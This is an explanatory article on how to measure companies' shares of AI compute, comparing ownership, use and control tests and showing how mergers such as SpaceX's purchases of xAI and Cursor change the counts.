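# Measuring compute shares in AI races: how to count mergers, shared cloud capacity and open-weight models

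## What a compute share measures

AI compute is the computing power of the specialised chips that developers use to research, train and run AI models. An actor's compute share is its AI compute divided by a stated total at a stated date. Forecasters and regulators use these shares to compare companies and countries, and the results depend heavily on what they count as the actor's compute and what they include in the total.

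At the end of 2025, for example, Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a newsletter article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, power and money going into AI. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, owned almost none and rented what it needed from cloud companies. Yet OpenAI may have had more compute available than Google DeepMind, Google's own AI lab. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates of 1.74 million units for OpenAI and 1.58 million for DeepMind, but the ranges overlap so much that DeepMind could have had more. The two are close because Google puts about half of its AI compute into its cloud business, which rents chips to outsiders and serves Google's models to companies. Google also uses part of the rest for advertising and other products.

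An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia sells most of them, called graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon designs Trainium. During training, the chips adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Inference means running the finished model for users. Developers also need chips for research, the many smaller runs that test ideas before they commit to a large one. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference and the rest for research and training.

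Analysts treat compute as an input to progress because, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* argues, developers need it for both large training runs and the experiments that lead to the next improvement. They also need it for inference, which earns the revenue that pays for more chips. But Epoch AI cautions that the developers with the most compute do not necessarily have the best models.

### The units

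Chips differ too much for a plain count to be of much use. The common remedy is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses a fleet as a number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform each second, divides it by the H100's figure of 1,979 trillion, and multiplies by the number of chips:

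H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s make 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 manages only 1,299 trillion, a ratio of about 0.66, and a million of those make 660,000 H100e. Two companies with a million chips each could thus differ by a factor of 3.5. ("8-bit" is the precision at which the chip stores each number. Epoch AI chose it because the major labs now widely use it for training as well as inference.)

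CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips), shows how much a growth rate depends on the unit. The company discloses its power capacity and disclosed chip counts up to 2024, and Epoch AI estimated the rest from Nvidia's sales mix. The H100e figure for 2024 below assumes that nearly all of CoreWeave's chips were then H100s or the similar H200s.

| CoreWeave's operating fleet | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
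|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 250,000 | 497,000 | 2.0× |
| Power | 360 MW | 850 MW | 2.4× |
| H100e | about 250,000 | 781,000 | 3.1× |

However, H100e measures performance on paper and leaves out memory, the speed of the links between chips and the quality of the software, all of which affect real work. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compared 8-bit computing power with an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model carries out long, multi-step tasks. Over the year, inference capacity grew 4.6 times and 8-bit computing power 2.6 times. A Russian-language news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that Nvidia's Blackwell generation supplied about 73 per cent of the inference capacity in mid-2026 but only 50 per cent of the peak computing power. The share of a company with nothing but average Blackwell chips would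 therefore rise by almost half if an analyst switched from H100e to the inference index. The index has weaknesses too, since Nvidia's GB300 reached about half of the predicted throughput in a check with one large model, Kimi K3.

Gigawatts are a convenient measure because companies disclose them. OpenAI, for example, has reported that its capacity grew from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025, whereas developers rarely list their chips. But the computing power each gigawatt supports depends on the chips. Based on the wattages in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a megawatt runs about 690 H100e if the chips are H100s and 1,210 H100e if they are GB200s, a Blackwell chip. Compute estimates also depend on whether the reported figure is IT power, which covers the servers and the equipment that connects them, or facility power, which adds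 cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI reads OpenAI's 1.9 GW as IT power. If it were facility power, the estimate of OpenAI's compute would drop from 1.74 million H100e to just over one million.

Measuring spending can give yet another result. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, or 42 per cent of what OpenAI spent. Measured by power, it was at about three-quarters of OpenAI's level at the end of the year, if a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors is accurate. Epoch AI offers three possible explanations: Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, it rents many cheaper non-Nvidia chips, and the two sets of accounts may not match. The first is a general problem with annual spending, because a yearly total is a poor guide to December capacity when a company is growing quickly. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute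 spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone, against $433 million for the whole of 2023.

A compute share can measure a stock or a flow. A chip fleet is a stock, which an analyst can count on a given day. Spending over a year is a flow, and so is training compute, the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If chips ran at a third of their peak 8-bit speed, a fleet of 100,000 H100e would need about three months for a run of that size, and a fleet of one million would need about nine days. An analyst can therefore infer little about the fleet behind a model from its training FLOP without also knowing how long the run took. Training FLOP also omits experiments and all inference. The size of a fleet,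 in turn, is a poor measure of the work done. When Epoch AI estimates the compute that a lab "uses", it means chips that are available to the lab and in operation, some of which may be idle at any moment.

### The total

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but not all of it was running. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the chips must then reach a data centre and be made operational. Epoch AI has no direct count of operating chips, so it uses the sales total from an earlier date as an approximation. A lag of one quarter gives about 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, and a lag of two quarters gives about 12 million.

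A holding of 1.7 million H100e, roughly OpenAI's, comes to about 9 per cent of the chips sold, 11 per cent of the 16 million and 14 per cent of the 12 million. These shares differ so much because the stock grows so fast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and on the totals above, the last three months of 2025 contributed a fifth of everything sold. New sales are still growing by about 2.5 times a year, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, so the choice of lag will continue to affect the shares.

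There is little evidence for any particular lag. CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of the year, but many buyers of GB200 racks waited months in early 2025 because the racks overheated. Epoch AI points out that a single lag for all chips is also a simplification, and gives an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest go straight into service. In that case, if 20 million H100e have been sold and the stock triples annually, a uniform one-year lag gives an operating total of 6.7 million, while the correct figure is 11.1 million.

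The more serious mistake is to divide operating chips by sold chips. OpenAI's 1.7 million is an estimate of operating compute, because it is based on the power of working data centres, so the 9 per cent above is too low as a share of either stock. Google owned about 5 million of the 20 million H100e sold and, with a one-quarter lag, about 4 million of the 16 million in operation, which is 25 per cent in both cases. Mixing the two stocks would change its share to 20 per cent (4 million over 20 million) or 31 per cent (5 million over 16 million). Two operating figures can also be inconsistent if they assume different lags. Epoch AI's later model of DeepMind allows for a range of lags and puts Google's operating fleet at 3.4 million, which would be 21 per cent of the older total of 16 million.

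The date of a total also matters. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* announced a cumulative total of more than 15 million H100e, well below the 20 million for the end of 2025. Both totals include retired chips, but Epoch AI expects this to have little effect because the newest chips make up most of the stock.

### Owners and users

Epoch AI publishes one dataset of chip owners and another of chip users, and most of the worked examples below use them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, also models owners and end-users separately.

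The owner dataset starts from chip sales. For Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the quarterly revenue from AI hardware, splits it among chip models using the company's earnings commentary, and divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. This gives 4.3 million Hopper chips (H100s and H200s) and 2.5 million Blackwells up to October 2025, outside China. Nvidia's chief executive has given round figures of 4 million and 3 million, so the Blackwell estimate is about 15 per cent below his. Epoch estimates the number of Google's TPUs less directly, from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them, and a model of what each chip costs to make.

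Epoch AI then assigns the chips to companies. TPUs go to Google and Trainium chips to Amazon. For Nvidia's chips, it relies mainly on Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and on analysts' estimates of how that half divides. Epoch AI checks the result against capital spending, which led it to raise Meta's portion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for 2025 from about 11 to 13 per cent. Because the largest buyers probably pay 5 to 10 per cent less per chip, it also raises their chip counts by 3 to 6 per cent. The definition of ownership is informal, and Epoch AI advises against using the figures to value a company's assets. Chips that a lab rents from a cloud company count as the cloud company's. The figures for most owners reflect deliveries, but those for xAI mainly reflect data-centre capacity already in operation, which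 is an inconsistency of the kind described above.

The user dataset covers five large American developers and asks how much compute each had for research, training and inference. For OpenAI, Epoch AI converts the disclosed 1.9 GW into chips, on the assumption that the company's fleet mirrors Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the 1.74 million from power. No such disclosure exists for DeepMind, so Epoch AI works down from what Google owns:

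4.98 million owned × 0.69 in operation × 0.46 for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e

Google owns a quarter of the world's compute, but DeepMind uses only part of it, so the lab can be no better supplied than OpenAI. The least certain figure is 0.46, DeepMind's share of Google's compute. It combines Google's statement that about half of its compute serves the cloud business with Epoch AI's guesses that DeepMind's work takes 35 per cent of that half and 57 per cent of the other.

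Both datasets express this uncertainty through Monte Carlo simulation. Epoch AI gives each uncertain input a range of plausible values, draws at random from all the ranges many times, and reports the median result and the interval containing the middle 90 per cent. Two owners' intervals may overlap largely because both depend on the same uncertain total of Nvidia sales. The ranking of the two owners can then be more certain than the overlap suggests. This reasoning applies much less to OpenAI and DeepMind, whose estimates rest mostly on different evidence.

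DeepMind's interval runs from 1.01 to 2.55 million H100e, or 6 to 16 per cent of a world operating total of 16 million. The true range of the share is probably somewhat narrower, because a shorter installation lag would raise both DeepMind's operating fleet and the world total.

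## Choosing the test for what counts as one actor

At the end of 2025, Amazon had about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips running on a campus in Indiana. The campus is part of Project Rainier, a set of data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates the campus's capacity at 470,000 H100e, about 3 per cent of the 16 million operating worldwide. Amazon owns these chips, and Anthropic is probably their only user, or at least the main one. Who controls them is less clear. Anthropic presumably decides which jobs run from day to day, but Amazon holds the site and might be able to take the capacity back.

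An analyst could assign the campus by any of these relationships. An ownership test assigns a chip to the company that bought or holds it. A use test assigns it to the company whose research, training or products run on it. A control test assigns it to the company that can decide what the chip does, including whether to withdraw it from someone else.

The tests give the same answer for a company that runs only its own work on its own chips. xAI, the developer of Grok, was close to this in 2025. About 550,000 of the roughly 615,000 H100e it used were in Colossus 1 and 2, its data centres near Memphis, Tennessee, and the rest came from smaller sites and cloud companies. SpaceX has since bought xAI, and Epoch AI now lists the lab as SpaceXAI. For the other large American labs, the answer depends heavily on the test.

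### Five labs, two rankings

The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of the compute five labs used in December 2025 with what each lab or its parent company owned. All figures are in millions of H100e.

| Lab | Used (median) | Used (90 per cent range) | Owned by lab or parent | Owned and operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | almost none | almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | about 5.0 | 3.4 |
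| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | almost none | almost none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | about 2.3 | 1.7 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | about 0.55 | about 0.55 |

For Google and Meta, only the last column leaves out chips still waiting for installation. The SpaceXAI ownership figure covers only Colossus. Epoch AI's documentation gives SpaceXAI's use as 0.635 million rather than 0.615 million, but the lab ranks fifth either way.

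Google owns the most compute, followed by Meta and, far behind, xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none. If compute is counted by use instead, OpenAI comes first, Anthropic third and Meta fourth. Counting what its lab uses rather than what Google owns cuts Google's share of the world's operating compute from 21 per cent to 10 per cent.

Although the compute ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic overlap, Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more compute, partly because it had raised about 50 per cent more money.

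The choice of test also changes how concentrated the industry looks. The five labs used about 6.1 million H100e, or 38 per cent of the operating total. The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The two groups differ because Microsoft and Amazon, which Epoch AI lists among the four largest owners, have labs of their own that are not in the table. Epoch AI has no good estimate of what those labs use. Chinese labs are also missing. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the dataset starts with American developers because its researchers know that part of the industry better.

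### Ownership: bargaining power and supply

Owners buy from the chip makers, so ownership is usually the best test for questions about purchasing power and future supply. By January 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of Blackwell racks, according to a media report that Epoch AI cites. Google can also use chips it designs itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100e to TPUs.

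Owning chips can make compute cheaper too. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepMind's compute costs less than $1 an hour per H100e, because TPUs are cheaper than Nvidia's chips and no outside cloud company takes a margin. For Meta's long-term cloud contracts, it assumes $1.20 to $1.50. At the midpoint of $1.35, a million H100e would cost at least $3 billion a year more than at DeepMind's rate.

But a large tenant can have bargaining power too. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, Nvidia said that one "AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI thinks this is very likely OpenAI, which describes itself in those words and owns almost no chips.

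Ownership can also be unclear. Outside investors or data-centre developers part-own some of xAI's sites through joint ventures, and will part-own Hyperion, a data centre that Meta is building. Other companies have pledged their chips as collateral for loans. Epoch AI generally assigns chips under either arrangement to the technology company, which is reasonable for a study of AI strategy but would be wrong for a study of who bears the losses in a default. Hyperscalers also rent capacity from others. Microsoft rents from neoclouds and supplies that capacity to its own customers, so its ownership share understates the size of its business.

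### Use: research and products

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold, from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. A series that counted only the compute it owned would have stayed close to zero throughout. Use is clearly the better test for anyone who wants to know what a lab can train, how many experiments it can run or how many customers it can serve.

A forecaster also has to decide which uses of compute to count. One interested in the next generation of models may want to count only research and training, leaving out the chips used to answer customers' requests. On that basis, OpenAI had roughly 900,000 H100e in 2025. DeepMind may have had about a million, which would put it ahead, but Epoch AI infers this from a broad line in the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and calls the evidence weak. (Epoch AI treats Alphabet and Google as one.) Anthropic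 spent most of its compute budget on research and training, so it would be closer to OpenAI on this measure than in the table.

It is also hard to tell where a lab ends and its parent company begins. Epoch AI counts all the compute used to run Gemini, DeepMind's main family of models, as DeepMind's, even in products that the lab doesn't manage. It tries to exclude advertising systems but says the line is unclear, and it has no firm rule on whether image and video models count as frontier AI. This matters little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which do almost nothing except develop and sell AI models. For Google and Meta, it is part of a much larger uncertainty about how they use their chips.

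### How Google and Meta divide their fleets

Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's share starts from Google's statement that about half of its compute serves the cloud business. The chief financial officer, who made the statement, expected just over half in 2026 but did not specify whether she was measuring power, money or computing speed. If *c* is the cloud share, *a* is DeepMind's part of the cloud compute and *b* is its part of the rest, then:

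DeepMind's share of Google's fleet = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

With *c* at one half, DeepMind has most of the fleet only if *a* and *b* add up to more than 100 per cent. Epoch AI's central values, 35 and 57, fall just short of that. Applied to the 3.42 million H100e that Google had in operation, they give this division:

| Work on Google's operating fleet | Millions of H100e |
|---|---|
| DeepMind: research, training and consumer products | 0.97 |
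| DeepMind: Gemini for business customers, through the cloud | 0.60 |
| Cloud: outside customers and other developers' models | 1.11 |
| Advertising, recommendations and other internal work | 0.74 |

The 35 per cent comes from a comparison with competitors. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, ranks Google third in AI for businesses, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Epoch AI accepts this ranking but not the firm's exact market shares. Since Anthropic probably needed less than a million H100e for all its inference, Google's business customers probably needed less than that too. The cloud half had 1.6 to 2 million H100e, so DeepMind's part of it was probably below 50 per cent.

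Evidence for the 57 per cent is weaker. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a category that consists mostly of shared AI research and development, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion on all research and development. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimates that DeepMind's training took roughly 40 per cent of all Google's compute. That would be 80 per cent of the non-cloud half, leaving a fifth for consumer Gemini, search, advertising, maps and everything else. Epoch AI notes that this is hard to reconcile with Google's own statement about the cloud. On the other hand, Google's advertising revenue is similar to Meta's, and Meta uses a lot of compute to choose advertisements.

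Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's fleet at 32 to 67 per cent, so even if the operating fleet were exactly 3.42 million, DeepMind could have anywhere from 1.1 to 2.3 million. Uncertainty about the number of chips and the installation lag widens that range only slightly, to the 1.0 to 2.5 million in the table. A better count of Google's chips would therefore narrow the range much less than a clear statement from Google about how it allocates them.

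Meta has no cloud business, so it divides its compute mainly between Meta Superintelligence Labs and recommender systems, the models that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI estimates the lab's share at 52 per cent of the 1.72 million H100e that Meta operated, with a range of 33 to 81 per cent, and adds about 90,000 that Meta may have rented. In mid-2025, analysts on a podcast guessed that recommenders used 50 to 60 per cent of Meta's chips. SemiAnalysis attributes to the lab about half of the compute that Meta added during the year.

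Meta's own statements leave unclear how much of its AI spending goes to recommenders. Early in 2025, the company said that most of its capital spending that year would go to its "core business", which includes recommenders but also ordinary buildings and equipment. Suppose that 51 per cent of all capital spending went to the core business and 70 per cent went to AI. If the 30 per cent not spent on AI all belonged to the core business, recommenders would get 21 per cent of the total, or 30 per cent of AI spending. Later in the year, Mark Zuckerberg promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute" but gave no number. Epoch AI describes its own estimate as rough and "vibe-sy".

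"About half" is therefore a sensible central guess for both companies, but the evidence differs between them and neither figure is a measurement. An analyst who needs a single figure for DeepMind or Meta's lab should report the whole range alongside it.

### Control: who could redirect or cut off capacity

In a crisis or a sudden race to finish a model, the current use of compute may matter less than who can reassign it. Google could move chips from advertising to DeepMind. Moving all of its internal compute, while leaving outside cloud customers alone, would raise the lab from 1.58 million H100e to about 2.3 million. Taking back the customers' capacity as well would raise it to 3.4 million. Meta could raise its lab from about 1 million to 1.8 million by switching off its recommenders. OpenAI has no parent company with other chips to give it, so it would stay at 1.74 million, behind Google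 and roughly level with Meta.

These are upper limits. Recommender systems support an advertising business that earns Meta more than $200 billion a year, and advertising pays for many of the chips, so neither company would readily give up that revenue. Chips that serve advertisements may also be spread across sites poorly suited to one large training run. Still, a partial shift would be enough to change the order in the table. Google would need to move only about 160,000 H100e, less than a quarter of its other internal compute, for DeepMind's central estimate to match OpenAI's.

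A test based on who can withdraw capacity produces a different ranking. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic relied mainly on Amazon and Google in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was getting 500,000 to 700,000 H100e from two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi. That is 42 to 59 per cent of the central estimate of Anthropic's total, so Anthropic could lose about half its compute in a dispute with Amazon. How quickly Amazon could withdraw the capacity would depend on the rental contract, and these contracts are mostly private.

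A lab can also lack control over chips that run its own models. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, OpenAI cannot move those chips to research. Epoch AI makes this point about "operational control" in its May 2026 article, and in later documentation it estimates such compute at up to about a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. An analyst might include these chips when measuring OpenAI's commercial reach, but should exclude them when measuring the compute OpenAI could use for training.

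Nobody publishes a dataset of control. Epoch AI states that its ownership data are meant to show which companies "control" the world's compute, but it assigns rented chips to the cloud company without examining who can redirect them. This is a fair approximation of who could cut a customer off, but a poor one of who makes everyday decisions, since a lab with a five-year lease on a data centre normally chooses what to run there. An estimate of control should therefore often be a range. OpenAI's would run from almost nothing, if its suppliers could withdraw at will, to the full 1.74 million, if they were firmly bound.

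### How the law groups companies

Legislators and courts have their own tests for when several companies count as one. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the safety and transparency of frontier AI, defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether directly or through intermediaries. In law, a "person" can be a company, so the definition covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies. The statute's list of definitions does not include "control".

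The law combines affiliates' revenue but not their compute. The copy of the statute on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, defines a "large frontier developer" as a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that all frontier developers must publish a transparency report before they release a frontier model, and large ones must also publish an annual framework for managing catastrophic risk.

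A separate compute threshold defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. This is in effect a use test, because it applies whether the developer owns or rents the chips. It applies to each model and does not add up affiliates' compute. Suppose a lab with $50 million of revenue belongs to a group with $10 billion. If the lab trains a model with 2×10²⁶ operations, it is a large frontier developer because of the group's revenue. But if the lab and a sister company each train a separate model with 0.6×10²⁶ operations, neither is a frontier developer, even though the group has used 1.2×10²⁶ in total. An analyst can use the affiliate definition to group compute, but should not present the result as SB 53's method.

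European competition law has a broader concept, the single economic unit, which is a set of companies that act as one business, whatever their legal form. An important case is the European Court of Justice's *Akzo Nobel & Ors v Commission* (2009). The European Commission had fined five companies of the Akzo Nobel group €20.99 million for their part in a cartel in choline chloride, an animal-feed additive. The parent company had not taken part itself, but it held all the shares in the other four, directly or indirectly. According to European Sources Online's summary, the court confirmed that a parent with 100 per cent of the shares is presumed to have decisive influence over a subsidiary's commercial policy. The parent can rebut the presumption by proving that the subsidiary acted independently.

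A later case made the economic unit depend on the business activity involved. Sumal, a Spanish company, bought two trucks from a subsidiary of Daimler between 1997 and 1999, and the Commission later found that Daimler had broken the cartel rules. The European Court of Justice held in its *Judgment in Case C-882/19 Sumal* (2021) that a buyer could seek damages from the subsidiary if the buyer proved that parent and subsidiary formed an economic unit. *The Court of Justice’s Sumal Judgment*, a commentary on the case, explains that besides the parent's shareholding, there had to be a specific link between the subsidiary's business and the infringement. The same parent can therefore belong to several economic units, with different subsidiaries in each.

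That idea suits Google well. For frontier models, the relevant actor would be the parent, DeepMind and the part of the cloud business that sells Gemini. For cloud rental, it would be the parent and the whole cloud business. An analyst who defines the actor by activity can explain why Google has a quarter of the world's compute in one study and a tenth in another. The comparison is limited, because the courts decide which companies must pay and don't need to divide a shared fleet between them or calculate a figure like 46 per cent.

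Neither legal test measures a lab's dependence on its suppliers. SB 53 and the European cases both concern power over a company, whereas a cloud provider may have power only over the chips the company rents. Anthropic could be legally independent of Amazon and still lose half its compute if Amazon withdrew. Assessing that risk requires the control test, even where the companies are legally separate.

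### Matching the test to the question

When the question concerns a legal duty, the statute's definition applies. Otherwise, the analyst should choose the test that fits the question and state whether the actor is the lab or the whole group. The figures below apply each test to Google and OpenAI at the end of 2025, in millions of H100e.

| Question | Test | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can bargain with chip makers and secure supply? | Ownership, whole group | 5.0 | almost none |
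| Who can do the most research and serve the most customers? | Use, lab only | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| How much could the group put into frontier AI without taking chips from cloud customers? | Control, power to redirect | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| How much would be left if cloud companies took back everything they rent out? | Control, power to withdraw | 3.4 | almost none |

The first row includes chips Google had not yet installed, because they were already part of its supply. The other rows include only chips in operation.

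## Counting compute after mergers, investments and team hires

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported that day in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. The chips stayed where they were, and xAI kept using them. But any table of compute owners now had to list SpaceX instead of xAI, and the accounts an analyst might use to estimate xAI's spending were combined with those of a much larger company.

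Deals like this change which company an analyst assigns a chip to, often without changing what the chip does. The analyst therefore has to separate this change in assignment from any real change in who can use how much compute.

### Four steps after a merger

The analyst first needs a date for the change of control, and large deals have several possible dates. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which makes AI coding software, had at least three. SpaceX obtained an option to buy the company in April and announced on 16 June that it had exercised the option, according to *Kirkland Advises Cursor on $60 Billion Acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), a press release from Cursor's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. An ownership share should normally use the date the purchase took effect, because the deal can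 fail until then. A forecaster who includes an agreed deal earlier should label it as a projection.

Proposed and completed deals are easy to confuse. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract relationships between AI organisations from more than 13,000 public documents and label each as proposed, established or ended. They checked a random sample of 50 by hand. They could not check four of these against their sources, and the only error they found in the rest was a mix-up between "proposed" and "established".

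The analyst must then decide whether to restate past figures. Suppose Meta bought SpaceXAI, raising its lab's compute overnight from 1.00 million to 1.61 million H100e. Without restatement, Meta's series shows 61 per cent growth, although nobody has installed a new chip. If the analyst instead adds SpaceXAI's compute to Meta's in every earlier year, the jump disappears. Restated figures are better for measuring how fast an actor builds or rents capacity, while unrestated figures are better for describing who controlled the compute at the time. Both are legitimate, but a chart that switches between them will mislead readers.

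The analyst must then remove dealings between the merged firms, so that chips one rents to the other aren't counted twice. If one company owns 500,000 H100e and rents 100,000 of them to the other, the merged group has 500,000, not 600,000. Double counting usually comes from adding the chips one company owns to the chips the other uses. Adding the chips each company uses avoids this, because the owner would be counted as using only 400,000.

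Finally, the analyst should check whether the two fleets are run together. Their combined size is a reasonable measure of how many customers the group can serve, since separate sites can answer separate requests. It is a poorer measure of the largest model the group can train, which depends on how many chips can work closely together on one job. Existing leases can also prevent the new owner from using part of a fleet for years.

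### SpaceX, xAI and Cursor

SpaceX has already restated its accounts to include xAI. Its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company's stock-market listing, includes xAI's results in every period it presents, even those before the merger. It does the same for X, the social network that xAI bought in March 2025. The stated reason is that both deals were "between entities under common control", meaning that Musk controlled the companies on both sides.

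Unlike xAI, Cursor was not under Musk's control before the purchase. Under ordinary American accounting rules, SpaceX therefore includes Cursor only from the date the deal closes, so its accounts for 2025 will contain xAI's spending but not Cursor's. An analyst who estimates compute from spending needs to allow for this, and to separate spending on data centres from spending on rockets and satellites.

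The merger of xAI and SpaceX on 2 February changed very little under a control test. Musk was already chief executive of both companies, and SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4 per cent of its votes after the listing. An analyst who groups companies by the person in control would have counted the two together before the merger. California's SB 53 might have done so too, since it treats companies under common control as affiliates. Grouping by person also raises the question of whether to include Tesla, which owns less AI compute. Musk runs Tesla but holds a much smaller share of its votes.

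The merger changed how analysts classify the lab. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes xAI before the purchase as the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the compute it used. A study that counts independent labs with their own chips would record a fall from one to zero, even though the merger did not immediately change the lab's access to chips.

It is less clear whether the lab and its chips have stayed together since the merger. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* reports that SpaceX has leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, while xAI continues on Colossus 2. xAI has also lost senior people. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports that a shareholder group, SOC Investment Group, complained that the filing did not mention an exodus of xAI's co-founders after the merger. These changes don't affect what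 SpaceX owns, but they matter to a forecaster who uses ownership to predict what the lab will produce.

With Cursor, the two companies shared compute before they merged. IDC (2026), a market research firm, says they had already been training Cursor's coding model, Composer, together on Colossus. Those chips were already part of xAI's fleet. If Cursor's part of the work had occupied 50,000 H100e (a made-up figure), an analyst who added it to a Colossus fleet of 550,000 would report 600,000, which is 9 per cent too high. Only chips that Cursor owned or rented elsewhere would add to the group's total.

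Channel Insider's *SpaceX Completes $60 Billion Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor* (2026) correctly presents the deal as a gain in compute for Cursor. The Next Web reports that Cursor has also claimed to have the largest fleet of GPUs in the world. Epoch AI's figures give little support for that claim. At the end of 2025, xAI owned about 0.55 million H100e at Colossus and Meta owned about 2.3 million. SpaceX would have had to more than quadruple its fleet in under eight months to reach Meta's end-of-2025 level. Cursor's claim also equates having access to a parent company's chips with owning them.

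The merger may still move some work between companies. Cursor's customers can use OpenAI's models as well as Composer, and requests to OpenAI's models run on chips that OpenAI or its cloud partners provide. OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intends to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the last day. If that happens, OpenAI will have more capacity for other work, and SpaceX may need more chips of its own to serve the same customers. An analyst should record the shift in use when it occurs, not at the date of the merger.

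### When a lab merges with its supplier

A merger between a lab and a company that rents chips to it changes the lab's ownership share but not, at first, its use share. CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's suppliers, had 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had bought CoreWeave then, OpenAI's ownership share would have risen from almost nothing to about 5 per cent of the 16 million H100e operating worldwide. Its use share would have stayed at 11 per cent, because the 1.74 million H100e it used already included whatever it rented from CoreWeave, and other customers would still have been using the rest of CoreWeave's chips.

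Adding the two figures would give 2.52 million H100e, but that total would be wrong because it double-counts the chips OpenAI rented from CoreWeave and treats other customers' chips as OpenAI's.

Concentration among owners would not change either. OpenAI owns almost no chips, so its name would replace CoreWeave's in the list. But OpenAI would gain more control over CoreWeave's chips. CoreWeave could no longer withdraw capacity from OpenAI, and OpenAI could take over chips rented to other customers as their contracts ended. Its use share would then rise over months or years, but only if it gave up the rental income.

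If the supplier has its own lab, the merger also combines two users. A merger of Google and Anthropic would barely change Google's share of owned chips. But DeepMind and Anthropic would together use 2.77 million H100e, or 17 per cent of the world's operating compute, compared with 10 per cent for DeepMind alone.

### Minority stakes

Cloud companies have more often bought part of a lab than a whole one. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, according to a news report cited by Cen and colleagues. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, starting with $1.25 billion for a minority stake. Google has also invested in Anthropic. Each of these investors also rents chips to the lab it invested in.

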